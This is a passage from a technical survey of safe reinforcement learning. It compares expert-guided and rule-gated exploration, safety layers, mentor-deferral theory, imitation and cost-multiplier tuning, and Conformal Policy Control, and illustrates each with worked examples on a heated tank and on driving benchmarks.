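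The expert's actions also need special treatment in training, because they come from states where the agent would have acted differently. In those states, EGPO uses a term from CQL that lowers the estimated values of the agent's own actions and raises those of the expert. Without this term, the success rate fell to 80%. An agent that received no driving reward and learned only to avoid interventions still reached 79%.

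### How EGPO performed

Peng and colleagues trained EGPO in the MetaDrive simulator for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving. They used 100 road scenes for training and 50 others for testing, and repeated each experiment five times. The expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The other agents drove without its help during testing. The cost in the table is the number of collisions per episode.

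| Method | Drives completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| CQL on expert data | 72% | 0.24 |
| DAgger | 66% | 0.67 |
| Trial and error with a cost limit (SAC-Lagrangian) | 65% | 2.21 |
| Behaviour cloning | 57% | 0.13 |

EGPO completed almost as many drives as the expert, with fewer than half the collisions. During training, when the expert could step in, EGPO committed almost no safety violations. Behaviour cloning and CQL had fewer collisions than EGPO in the tests but completed fewer drives. The cloned agent drove very cautiously, averaging 15 km/h compared with EGPO's 27.5 km/h.

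Peng and colleagues also trained agents with weaker experts, which completed only 60% or 30% of drives. These agents had more collisions during training and earned lower returns. The researchers suspect that a poor expert intervenes erratically, which confuses the learner. Performance also fell as η rose above 0.05, since a stricter gate leaves the agent less room to explore.

In a preliminary trial, a person supervised the agent and took over by pressing a paddle on the steering wheel. After 15,000 steps, the agent completed 90% of its test drives, having had 6 collisions or other violations during training. SAC-Lagrangian needed 185,000 steps to reach 94% and had 452 violations along the way. An agent that cloned 15,000 steps of the same person's driving completed no test drives. These results are encouraging but come from one driver on one map.

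There is also a theoretical reason to use the expert's probabilities as a gate. Suppose the choice is among separate actions, each either safe or unsafe, and the expert takes unsafe ones with a total probability of at most ε. Any action that the expert takes with a probability above ε must then be safe. Peng and colleagues prove a broader result, which limits the expected discounted number of failures in training to

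(ε / (1 − γ)) · (1 + 1/η + γK / (1 − γ))

where K is the size of the largest set of actions that the gate accepts in any state. The factor ε / (1 − γ) is the limit for the expert driving alone. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 2, the second factor is 219, so the theorem allows 219 times the expert's limit. The proof also needs the agent's probability for any action to be at most 1. That is always true for separate actions, but the probability density of a continuous steering angle can exceed 1.

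### SaGui: a guide that doesn't know the task

EGPO needs an expert that can already do the task. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) instead uses an expert trained only to stay safe. Its method, SaGui, first trains this expert, called the guide, in a simulator, where accidents do no harm. The guide receives penalties for unsafe events and a bonus for moving around, but no reward for any particular task. A second policy, the student, then learns the real task with the guide's help.

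The student earns a bonus for actions that the guide would be likely to take, and the weight of this bonus rises when the student is unsafe and falls when it is safe. The student controls each episode until the first unsafe event. The guide then takes over until the episode ends, which prevents rapid switching between the two.

But the expert takes over only after something has gone wrong. That is acceptable if the safety limit allows a few minor violations per episode, as it does in these experiments. It would be useless for the tank, where the first overshoot ruins the batch.

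Yang and colleagues tested SaGui in Safety Gym, where a simulated robot must reach a goal without touching hazards. The easiest of the three tasks had one fixed hazard, and the hardest had eight hazards in new positions each time. The researchers ran every method ten times. Only SaGui and EGPO stayed within the safety limit throughout training, and EGPO had the advantage of an expert trained on the target task.

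When the learners had to act alone, SaGui's student was safe but EGPO's agent was not. In the driving tests, however, EGPO's agent had fewer collisions than its expert, so how safely an agent acts alone seems to depend on the task and on how safety is defined.

Other ways of sharing control worked less well. When the student collected all the data, it exceeded the cost limit early in training. When the guide collected all of it, the student never learned a policy that was both safe and good at the task. Gradually reducing the guide's share of control on a fixed schedule was unsafe on the two harder tasks.

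SaGui assumes the simulator reproduces the real costs and the simulator's cost limit is at least as strict as the real one. If the real hazards behave differently, the guide may be unsafe too. The comparison leaves out the guide's training in the simulator, which is reasonable if one guide serves many tasks.

### Guardian: correcting the action with a rule

*Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule written by engineers instead of an expert policy. The rule defines which actions are allowed in each state. If the agent proposes a forbidden action, the program replaces it with the nearest allowed one. The agent learns from a fixed dataset and new experience together.

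The rule also applies when the agent updates its value estimates, so the targets include only allowed actions. If the rule forbids high heat near the tank's limit, the lucky estimate of 9 can't spread to earlier states. Cai and colleagues prove that repeating these updates converges to the best values achievable under the rule.

On 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of new experience per game, the method averaged 3.02 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. RLPD, the method it builds on, averaged 2.07, and the best competitor averaged 2.69. The medians were much closer, at 1.25 for the new method and 1.23 for that competitor.

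In a separate test on the game Seaquest, the median time to the first rule violation was 9,634 steps. The median for the next best method, a learned classifier that blocks unsafe actions, was 4,156 steps. If the program replaced every forbidden action, there should have been no violations. Either the rule didn't cover everything the test counted as a violation, or the agent ran without full protection.

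Removing the protection lowered the score in all six games where Cai and colleagues tried it. On Qbert, the score fell from 17,464 to 13,867. It fell further, to 13,478, when they kept the corrected actions but removed the rule from the value targets. In that setup, the agent's value estimates include actions it can never take, so it plans as if those actions were available.

Game scores are weak evidence about physical safety. They also vary within the paper, where the method scores 7,245 on Seaquest in the main comparison but 3,062 in a comparison of safety mechanisms. The idea of a "nearest" command is also questionable for a joystick, because there is no obvious distance between firing and moving left. It makes more sense for a heater dial or a steering angle.

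### Confidence-based driving

*Continuous Improvement of Self-Driving Cars Using Dynamic Confidence-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Cao et al., 2023) pairs a learned driving policy with the car's default policy. The learned policy drives only where the data give enough confidence that it will do at least as well as the default. As the car collects more data, the learned policy can take over in more situations.

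This gate resembles safe policy improvement applied at each moment of a drive. The agent takes control only when its uncertainty is low and there is evidence that it improves on the expert. Cao and colleagues report that the combined system matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage, in simulation and on an experimental vehicle. They also demonstrated it on a vehicle at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics.

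### Training with the safety layer in place

Engineers can train an agent without protection and add the gate afterwards. This is simpler, but the gate then takes the agent to states it never encountered in training. Geiger and Straehle analyse this problem for a safety layer, which replaces each unsafe action with a safe one.

One example is a car that imitates a driver who always keeps a constant distance from the vehicle ahead. The imitator occasionally gets too close. Without a safety layer, it then enters an unsafe state, but it has learned how to recover. A safety layer added after training blocks the unsafe state and sends the car to the side strip instead. The car was never there in training, and it stays there for the rest of the run.

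If the car gets too close with probability 0.001 per step, it will spend on average about 5 steps of a 100-step run on the side strip (0.001 × 100² / 2), and about 20 steps of a 200-step run. An imitator that had trained with the layer would have learned to drive back onto the road, so doubling the length of the run would only double its expected time on the strip.

The general result compares the imitator's total cost with the demonstrator's. Let T be the length of the run, ε the difference between the distributions of states and actions that the two produce, and c the highest possible cost per step. The gap in total cost is at most

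- 2εTc if the safety layer is present in training and in operation.
- 4εT²c / ν if it is present only in operation, where ν is the probability of the demonstrator's rarest state.

In the second case, ε describes the imitator before the layer is added. With ε = 0.0001, T = 100, c = 1 and ν = 1, the limits are 0.02 and 4. Doubling the length of the run raises them to 0.04 and 16. Geiger and Straehle also prove that the quadratic growth occurs in some environments, so a better proof could not remove it. The growth stops when the error approaches its maximum of one unit of cost per step.

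The result assumes finite numbers of states and actions, a demonstrator who always acts safely, and a layer that changes only actions the demonstrator never takes. It also assumes that both kinds of training come equally close to the demonstrator's behaviour, although training with the layer may be harder.

An experiment on a dataset of about 1,500 recorded highway car trajectories found a much smaller difference. The table shows the average distance between the imitated and real trajectories over four seconds, for two types of policy network.

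| Safety layer | Error, Gaussian network | Error, flow network | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.44 | 13% and 11% |
| Only in operation | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0% |
| In training and operation, version 1 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0% |
| In training and operation, version 2 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0% |

The layer prevented every crash but reduced accuracy, whether or not it was used in training. Four seconds may be too short for a quadratic error to build up. The test was also less realistic because the other cars followed their recorded paths and never reacted to the imitator.

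### Asking a mentor for help

Some theoretical work studies agents that decide when to ask for help. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that considers many possible models of the world. The agent judges each policy by the reward it would expect in the worst model it still finds plausible. Such an agent would explore very little, so at any step it may hand control to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe.

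Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes a kind of event that has not happened before. The agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models, and the agent would need far more computing power than any real system has. The guarantee also covers only new kinds of event, so it does not rule out another overshoot if the tank has overshot before.

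*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assigns each decision a probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, because one catastrophe ends everything. Even a 99.9% chance of survival per decision leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 decisions.

Without further assumptions, any agent that can ask a mentor for help either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. An agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that it could learn in an ordinary setting, where catastrophes can't happen, and if advice about one situation also applies to similar ones. The agent's shortfall relative to the mentor and the share of decisions for which it needs help then both approach zero as the number of decisions grows.

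The second assumption is reasonable for a tank that warms gradually, where advice at 70 °C is probably still good at 70.1 °C. It fails at a temperature where the reaction suddenly runs away. In both papers, the guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent that only matches a careless mentor still meets it.

### Steering back to familiar states

If no expert is available, the agent can learn to return to states that the data cover well. Ordinary offline training doesn't teach this, because it updates the policy only at recorded states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCAS, which creates an unfamiliar state ŝ by adding random noise to a recorded state s. The policy should then choose an action that leads from ŝ to s′, the state that followed s in the data.

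For example, suppose the tank was once at 78 °C and cooled to 76 °C at the next step. SCAS might change the first temperature to 80 °C and train the policy to choose a heater setting that brings the tank as close as possible to 76 °C. The policy maximises the average over the data of

(1 − λ) · Q(s, π(s)) − λ · exp(α(V(s′) − V(s))) · ‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖²

where M is a learned model that predicts the next state and V is the estimated value of a state. The number λ balances reward against correction. The exponential gives more weight to transitions that led to better states, so the agent returns to good familiar states rather than to any familiar state. With α = 1, a transition that raises the value by 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as one that leaves it unchanged.

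Mao and colleagues compared SCAS with two earlier correction methods, SDC and OSR, on 12 D4RL datasets with simulated running robots. SCAS used the same settings for every dataset and scored a total of 810, compared with 715 for SDC, 607 for OSR and 699 for TD3+BC. Its lead over SDC came mostly from one robot, Hopper, whose four datasets contributed about 83 points of the difference.

The researchers also disturbed the robots during the tests by adding noise to their actions for a varying number of steps. SCAS did better than TD3+BC, CQL and SDC at every level of disturbance. These results are closer to the method's purpose than the ordinary scores, although the tests still measured reward rather than accidents.

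The same penalty discourages unfamiliar actions. When there is no noise and each action has one fixed result, the policy that minimises the penalty uses only actions from the data and chooses each in proportion to its recorded frequency times exp(αV), where V is the value of the state it leads to. But this doesn't protect against rare actions that look good by luck. If the states after low, medium and high heat have estimated values of 5, 6 and 9, and α = 1, the tank's policy will choose high heat 60% of the time, even though only 2 of the 54 records use it.

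Jiang and colleagues criticise SCAS for relying on a model that predicts a single next state, which works badly in random environments. Suppose high heat takes the tank to 79 °C 80% of the time and to 95 °C the other 20%. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict the mean, 82.2 °C, which is never the actual next temperature.

DASP rewards actions according to the expected logarithm of the data density at the next state. The logarithm penalises even a small chance of a very unfamiliar result. An action that always leads to a density of 0.01 scores −4.6, while one that leads equally often to densities of 0.1 and 0.0001 scores −5.8, although its average density is five times as high. DASP trains a network to compress the state and action into features of the likely outcome, and estimates the density from those features without predicting the next state explicitly.

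Both methods have limits that a good expert would not share. SCAS trains only on states close to the recorded ones, so it offers little help after a large disturbance. Familiar states can also be dangerous. A policy that seeks dense data could heat a cold tank close to its limit if the data is dense there.

Recovery policies aim for safe states instead of familiar ones. In *Recovery RL* (2021), Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues train a critic to estimate the risk of each action, using earlier data that include violations. When the risk is too high, a separate policy takes over and tries to reduce it. The method needs no expert, but it does need examples of failure. Yang and colleagues point out that a recovery policy only rescues the agent and leaves it to explore alone, while SaGui's guide also helps it explore.

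## Choosing how far the agent may depart from the expert

SPIBB's count threshold, TD3+BC's imitation weight and the strictness of a runtime gate all set how far the agent may depart from the expert. If the limit is too tight, the agent can't improve on the expert, but loosening it too much lets the agent make harmful errors. The performance difference lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning theory, shows how large the improvement and the harm can be.

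### The price of deferral

The lemma uses the advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a once and then following the expert, and V(s) is the value of following the expert from the start. If we treat the tank's action values as Q, V is 4.8 near the limit, so medium heat has an advantage of 1.2 and high heat has an advantage of −8.8.

Now take the combined system, in which the agent acts in some states and defers to the expert in the rest. Its gain over the expert alone is

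gain = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

where E is the average over the states and actions that the combined system meets, and a visit t steps from the start has a weight proportional to γᵗ. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) gives the lemma in this form and credits it to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits work by Howard from 1960.

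*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) includes a short proof that the gain equals the discounted sum of the expected advantages. The expected advantage of one step is the expected value of r + γV(s′) − V(s). If we multiply each step's expected advantage by γᵗ and add them up, every V cancels except the first. This leaves the system's discounted return minus V at the start, which is the gain.

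V is the average of Q over the expert's own actions, so those actions have an average advantage of zero. Deferred states therefore add nothing, and the formula becomes

gain = (share of visits where the agent acts) × (its average advantage there) / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99, a share of 0.7 and an estimated advantage of 0.02, the estimated gain is 0.7 × 0.02 / 0.01 = 1.4. If the true advantage is 0.03 lower, at −0.01, the result is a loss of 0.7.

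By the same formula, deferring in one more group of states reduces the gain only if the agent is better than the expert there. Suppose the 0.7 consists of well-recorded states with a share of 0.5 and an advantage of 0.03, and thinly recorded states with a share of 0.2 and an advantage of −0.005. The first group contributes 1.5 to the gain and the second −0.1. Deferring in the second group would raise the gain from 1.4 to 1.5, while deferring in the first would lose the 1.5 that group contributes.

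This calculation assumes that changing the gate does not change the visits, which is rarely quite true. The lemma averages over the combined system's visits, but the dataset records the visits of whoever collected it. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration changes the policy only a little at each update, so the visits also change only a little. However, *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that existing versions with function approximation, such as neural networks, are not guaranteed to improve the policy at every step.

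### Fixed weights and schedules

The simplest way to set the balance is to pick one imitation weight and keep it. Many methods measure departure from a reference policy b by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(a | s) / b(a | s)) over the agent's own actions. The agent then maximises

expected Q − w · KL(π ‖ b)

where w is the imitation weight. The best policy for this objective gives each action a probability proportional to b(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / w). The table applies it to the tank, with the expert as the reference and the lucky estimate of 9 for high heat.

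| Imitation weight w | Use of high heat | Overshoots per decision | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 5% | 1.0% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 7% | 1.4% | 4.6 |
| 5 | 10% | 2.0% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 25% | 5.0% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 66% | 13.3% | −0.8 |

A weight of 5 happens to match an overshoot limit of 2%, but nobody could have worked that out from the weight alone. The agent does worse than the expert at all four weights, because the value term shifts probability towards the action with the highest estimate, and that estimate is wrong. The penalty only limits the size of the shift.

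A schedule changes the weight w during training. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared three schedules for their method, DRCORL. The first kept w at 50, the second set it to 100/√t in training epoch t, and the third set it to 100/(t + 4). By epoch 100, w is 50, 10 and about 1, respectively. The second schedule gave the highest reward and trained stably. The comparison doesn't show that the gradual change itself helped, because the schedules also differ in how much imitation they apply overall. Still, starting close to the reference policy and gradually loosening the penalty is plausible, since the value estimates are poor at first.

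### Multipliers

If the aim is to keep cost within a limit, the agent can adjust the balance itself. It subtracts λ times the expected cost from the expected reward and raises λ whenever the cost exceeds the limit, as EGPO did to limit interventions.

Multipliers can be unstable. Suppose the tank's reward measured only speed, with 9 for high heat and 6 for medium, and each overshoot had a cost of 1. High heat would be worth 9 − 0.2λ and medium heat 6, so the best policy would always use high heat when λ is below 15 and never when it is above 15. The limit of 0.02 would allow high heat 10% of the time, but the agent would swing between always and never using it as λ crossed 15. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *Safe CoR* that multipliers destabilise learning, and that an agent which often breaks the limit early in training can become too cautious.

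Offline training adds another problem because the agent can only estimate its cost. If both recorded uses of high heat ended well, the estimated cost of high heat is zero, so λ does not rise.

### DRCORL: switching between reward and cost

DRCORL replaces the multiplier with three zones. When the estimated cost is clearly below the limit, the agent follows the gradient for reward, which is the direction that raises estimated reward fastest. When the cost is clearly above the limit, it follows the gradient for lower cost. In between, it combines the two. If the angle between the gradients exceeds 90°, they conflict, and the algorithm first removes from each the part that works against the other. For example, the gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1) become (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.6, 1.2), and their average improves both objectives. If the gradients were exactly opposite, nothing would be left of either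 and the agent would not change.

Guo and colleagues judge which zone applies by training an ensemble of cost critics and taking the mean of their estimates plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They argue that errors in estimating cost are more dangerous than errors in estimating reward, because an agent that underestimates cost may break the limit without any sign of it. The ensemble doesn't help when all its critics underestimate cost because of the same records, in which costs were low by chance.

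In all three zones, DRCORL also applies a KL penalty when the agent's policy departs from the one that produced the data. It represents the data-producing policy with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action by removing the noise in steps. This model can represent several distinct ways of acting in one state, but it needs roughly ten or more steps per action. DRCORL therefore uses it only in training, to indicate how to make a proposed action more typical of the data. The finished agent is a simpler network that outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions.

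This form of KL penalty also works better than a squared penalty when a car can pass an obstacle on either side. Under the KL penalty, a Gaussian policy fits the data's policy best when it concentrates on one side, because the data contain almost no cases of driving straight ahead.

Guo and colleagues tested DRCORL on four simulated robots from the DSRL benchmark, with a limit on the cost of each episode. In the table, a cost of 1 is the maximum allowed. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag are earlier offline algorithms with a multiplier added.

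| Robot | Cloning: reward, cost | BCQ-Lag: reward, cost | BEAR-Lag: reward, cost | DRCORL: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99, 4.36 | 0.99, 8.40 | −1.01, 0.00 | 0.88, 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.98, 19.04 | 1.06, 63.94 | 0.95, 104.45 | 0.86, 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.76, 12.14 | 0.81, 14.92 | 0.26, 124.05 | 0.68, 0.79 |
| Walker2d | 0.78, 5.38 | 0.80, 0.07 | 0.76, 0.80 | 0.74, 0.30 |

Of the seven methods compared, only DRCORL met the limit on every robot. The costs of the two multiplier methods ranged from zero to more than 100 times the limit.

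The cloning column shows that the data's policy is not a safety expert here, since copying it breaks the limit on all four robots. The penalty keeps the agent near familiar actions, and the safety comes from the cost critics and the zones. This weakens the theoretical guarantee too. Guo and colleagues prove that the agent's expected total cost exceeds that of the data's policy by at most

(c + γA) · √(2D) / (1 − γ)²

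where c is the highest cost per step, D limits the KL divergence between the two policies in every state, and A is a term for the cost advantage of the data's policy over the agent. With γ = 0.99, c = 1, A = 0 and a very small D of 0.0001, the bound allows an extra cost of 141. The discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound says nothing. To limit the extra cost to 1, D would have to be 0.000000005.

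### Safe CoR: one expert for reward and one for safety

Kwon and colleagues guide the agent with two experts. The reward expert pursues reward with little or no regard for safety, and the safe expert puts the safety limit first. A score called the constraint reward (CoR) measures which of them the agent currently resembles:

CoR = (1 + d_r/3)⁻² / [(1 + d_r/3)⁻² + (1 + d_s/3)⁻²]

Here d_r is the root-mean-square distance from the agent's state to all the reward expert's recorded states, and d_s is the same for the safe expert. Equal distances give a score of 0.5. If d_r is 3 and d_s is 6, the score is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.11) = 0.69.

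Safe CoR adds 0.1 times this score to the reward and 0.01 times the score to the cost, and both weights stay fixed. The agent therefore earns a bonus for resembling the reward expert but faces a tighter cost limit. In one task the limit is 0.025 per step, so a score of 0.5 uses up a fifth of it and a score of 1 would use up two fifths.

The score is a crude measure of resemblance. The mean squared distance to a set of points equals the squared distance to their average plus their spread, so d_r and d_s depend only on each expert's average state and how widely its states vary. If a safe expert kept the tank at 60 °C half the time and 80 °C the other half, an agent at 70 °C would score as closest to it, even though the expert never kept the tank at that temperature. The score also ignores the action, so medium and high heat get the same score until the temperature changes.

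Still, the method worked well with some algorithms. On the MetaDrive driving simulator, Kwon and colleagues added it to several constrained reinforcement learning algorithms, including OffTRC.

| Driver | Violations per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward expert | 25.6 | 97% |
| Safe expert | 9.1 | 62% |
| OffTRC | 23.3 | 94% |
| OffTRC with Safe CoR | 8.9 | 93% |

The combination had about as few violations as the safe expert and succeeded nearly as often as the reward expert. With another algorithm, CPO, violations fell by only 14.5%. With a third algorithm, SDAC, the success rate fell from 17% to 2%.

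Tests on a real wheeled robot, the Jackal, were also mixed. The paper's abstract reports 39% better performance and 88% fewer violations, but these figures match only the results for SDAC. Even after that improvement, SDAC's cost was 58, more than twice the limit of 25. CPO improved more convincingly. Its cost fell from 36.2 to 12.6, its violations fell from about 19 to none, and its reward nearly doubled. OffTRC had no violations with or without Safe CoR.

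A separate experiment with SDAC in a simulated navigation task shows the effect of each weight. Adding the score only to the reward gave the highest reward, 21.8, but a cost of 27.2, above the limit of 25. Adding it only to the cost gave a reward of 18.6 and a cost of 22.4. Adding it to both gave a reward of 19.3 and a cost of 21.7. Imitating any one of the experts alone, by a more direct method, left the cost above the limit.

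### Why tuning by trial defeats the purpose

Researchers usually choose a fixed weight, a schedule or a pair of weights by trying several. Kwon and colleagues, for example, changed SDAC's caution setting after it performed poorly at the first value. Such trials do no harm in a simulator, but in a real plant each one runs an agent that nobody has shown to be safe.

If engineers tried the four weights from 10 down to 1 on the tank, for 500 decisions each, they could expect about 108 overshoots, most of them from the weight they then rejected. If the expert made all 2,000 decisions, they could expect 20.

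Data from the expert can stand in for trials of the agent at different imitation weights. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that trials seem unavoidable because an imitation weight has no direct meaning in terms of risk, which depends on the actions that weight produces. But the paper also points out that the agent's designers know exactly how its action probabilities differ from the expert's. They can therefore count each of the expert's records in proportion to how much more often the new policy would choose that action than the expert would. This is importance weighting, a basic tool of off-policy evaluation, which estimates one policy's results from another's data.

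Suppose the expert has made 1,000 decisions near the limit. It used high heat in 50 of them, and 10 of those 50 overshot. For a policy that uses high heat twice as often, each overshoot gets a weight of 2, so the estimated risk is 10 × 2 / 1,000 = 2%.

Doing this for many policies and choosing the boldest one that appears to meet the limit brings back the problem of lucky estimates, because the choice favours policies whose estimated risk is too low. For example, if both uses of high heat in the tank's original 54 records ended well, the records contain no overshoot. Every policy would then have an estimated risk of zero, including one that always chose high heat.

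### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues build a correction for this into the choice itself. Their method needs a safe policy, an optimised policy trained in any way at all, and a risk tolerance α, such as a 2% chance of an overshoot. It works as follows:

1. Set aside some of the safe policy's data, called calibration data, that played no part in training the optimised policy.
2. Define a range of policies between the safe one and the optimised one.
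3. Starting from the safe end, estimate each policy's risk from the calibration data, with an allowance for limited data.
4. Stop when the estimate exceeds α, and use the last policy that passed.

The policies in between come from a limit β on the likelihood ratio, which is the optimised policy's probability for an action divided by the safe policy's. Each action's probability is proportional to

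min(π(a | s), β · b(a | s))

where π is the optimised policy and b is the safe one. If β is small enough, the second term is the smaller one for every action, and the result is the safe policy. If β is very large, the result is the optimised policy.

Suppose the tank's optimised policy uses high heat 98% of the time and each of the other settings 1% of the time.

| Limit β | Low | Medium | High | Overshoots | True value |
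|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.014 or less | 70% | 25% | 5% | 1.0% | 4.80 |
| 0.03 | 53% | 39% | 8% | 1.6% | 4.68 |
| 0.044 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 2.0% | 4.55 |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 83% | 16.7% | −2.42 |
| 20 or more | 1% | 1% | 98% | 19.6% | −3.81 |

The expert uses high heat 5% of the time and so has a 1% risk per visit. A tolerance of 2% allows the agent to double that use, to 10%, which happens at a β of about 0.044. At a β of 2, the agent would use high heat 83% of the time, because the limit applies before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

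The policy that just meets the tolerance has a true value of 4.55, below the expert's 4.8. The method controls the risk the user specified but does nothing to ensure that the new policy earns more than the expert.

### The allowance for limited data

To estimate a policy's risk, the method imagines one more decision that turns out as badly as possible. The estimate is

(Σ wᵢℓᵢ + w_max · B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max)

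Here ℓᵢ is the loss in record i, such as 1 for an overshoot and 0 otherwise, and B is the largest possible loss. The weight wᵢ is the policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the data-collecting policy's probability of taking it. The weight of the imagined decision, w_max, is the largest weight that could occur.

With the expert's 1,000 decisions and 10 overshoots, the policy that doubles high heat has an estimated risk of (20 + 2) / (1,000 + 2) = 2.2%, so it fails. The highest share of high heat that passes is about 9.1%, instead of 10%. With only 100 decisions and one overshoot, the limit would be about 5.05%, barely above the expert's own share.

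The allowance also corrects for the two lucky records. If we treat the tank's 54 decisions as the expert's, with no overshoots among them, the method permits high heat about 5.5% of the time, whereas with the simple estimate of zero risk it would have permitted high heat every time. With fewer than 49 decisions, even the expert would fail the test for a 2% tolerance, and the method would just return the expert's policy.

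### Why the search starts at the safe end

Earlier conformal methods assumed that risk only rises or only falls as the setting changes, which isn't always true for policies. Suppose the optimised policy instead chose medium heat 98% of the time and low and high heat 1% each. It would overshoot in only 0.2% of decisions. But at a β of 0.2, the numbers in the formula are 0.01 for low, 0.05 for medium and 0.01 for high. High heat then has a probability of 1/7, and the overshoot risk is 2.9%, higher than under either original policy.

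Prinster and colleagues handle this by requiring every smaller β to pass as well. In this example, the search would stop at a β of about 0.05 or earlier and never reach the optimised policy, even though that policy is safer than the expert and has a true value of 5.89. For the sake of safety, the method sometimes rejects a good policy because a mixture of that policy and the expert fails.

### Acting under the limit

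The agent can follow the chosen policy through rejection sampling. It draws a proposed action from the safe policy, accepts it with probability

min(1, π(a | s) / (β · b(a | s)))

and draws again if it rejects the proposal. For the first tank policy, with β at 0.044, it accepts high heat every time, medium heat about 90% of the time and low heat about 32% of the time. The accepted actions are then 45% low, 45% medium and 10% high, and each decision takes two proposals on average. The machine never carries out a rejected proposal.

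The agent can also draw proposals from the optimised policy, which is the better choice when β is large. Here, that would take about 45 proposals per decision, because the agent would reject high heat nearly every time. Either way, the user can change the tolerance without retraining the agent, and the agent never has to calculate the total that rescales the probabilities. That total is hard to compute when there are very many possible actions, such as all the sequences of a protein.

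### The guarantee and its assumptions

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the next action is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where ε measures stability, the expected relative change in the chosen β when one data point replaces another. With α = 0.02, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.03. For rare accidents, even a slightly unstable choice of β can therefore add half as much again to the tolerated risk.

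The proof also requires the policy to change smoothly with β. The likelihood-ratio limit ensures this, since doubling β can at most double or halve the probability of any action. Designers can check this property without knowing anything about the environment, which is an advantage over methods that assume a particular model of it.

Other assumptions are harder to check:

- The safe policy's true risk must be within the tolerance.
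- The optimised policy must give some probability to every action that the safe policy might take, and the reverse.
- The mix of situations must stay the same between calibration and operation.
- The proof uses exact weights, which take too long to compute. The working version treats all past policies as one mixture and estimates w_max from a sample.

The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. Suppose the tank is near its limit in 10% of decisions and can't overshoot in the others. An average risk of 2% would then permit an overshoot in 20% of near-limit decisions, the same rate that constant high heat produces. To protect the tank, engineers would have to calibrate on near-limit decisions alone, as in the example above, which leaves them less data.

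### Three experiments

The first experiment used answers to medical questions that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written and another model had split into separate claims. The task was to keep as many true claims as possible while limiting the share of false ones among those kept. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the false share stayed within every target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as competing methods, often many more. But the experiment used a related method from the same paper, which set a cut-off on confidence scores rather than blending two policies, so it tests the search from the safe end but not the likelihood-ratio limit.

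The second experiment did use the limit. A program chose which records to learn from next in three regression datasets, on robot arm kinematics, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. Prinster and colleagues marked some records as forbidden by an artificial rule. With a tolerance of 20%, the program kept its rate of forbidden choices under control while its predictions improved. In some cases it predicted better than the version with no limit. (The robot arm data are a fixed table of numbers, so the program never controlled a robot.)

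In the third, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial problem that imitates protein design. Sequences that break the problem's rules are worthless, and without control, more than 80% of proposals soon broke them. With control, the share that broke the rules followed the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer tests.

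In an additional experiment, Prinster and colleagues tried a standard method of optimising under unknown constraints at three sampling temperatures. It broke the constraint more often than the 40% target at all three. Adding the likelihood-ratio limit brought the rate well below 40% each time, with similar or better rewards, which supports the claim that calibration can replace tuning. But tolerances of 20% to 60% are suitable when a violation only wastes a computer test, and none of these experiments shows how their method performs at the 1% or 2% that a plant might accept.

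### From single decisions to long runs

All of this treats each decision separately and assumes that situations arise in the same proportions whichever policy is in charge. That assumption can fail in control tasks, where each action changes the next state. Suppose the expert takes the tank near its limit ten times a day, with a 1% risk of overshooting each time, or an average of 0.1 overshoots a day. A new policy that goes there 20 times a day with a 2% risk meets the tolerance per visit but averages 0.4 overshoots a day. The calibration data come from the states the safe policy visits, whereas the performance difference lemma depends on the states the new system visits.

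Small risks also add up. Over 50 visits, a 2% risk per visit gives a 64% chance of at least one overshoot, compared with 39% for the expert.

One response is to treat a whole run as a single action and count an accident anywhere in the run as the loss. The probabilities of the environment's random events then cancel out of the likelihood ratio, leaving the product of the ratios at each step. But if each action in a 100-step run is 1.1 times as likely under the new policy, the whole run is almost 14,000 times as likely. To keep the ratio for the run below 2, the average ratio per step could be no more than about 1.007, so the agent would have to stay extremely close to the expert.

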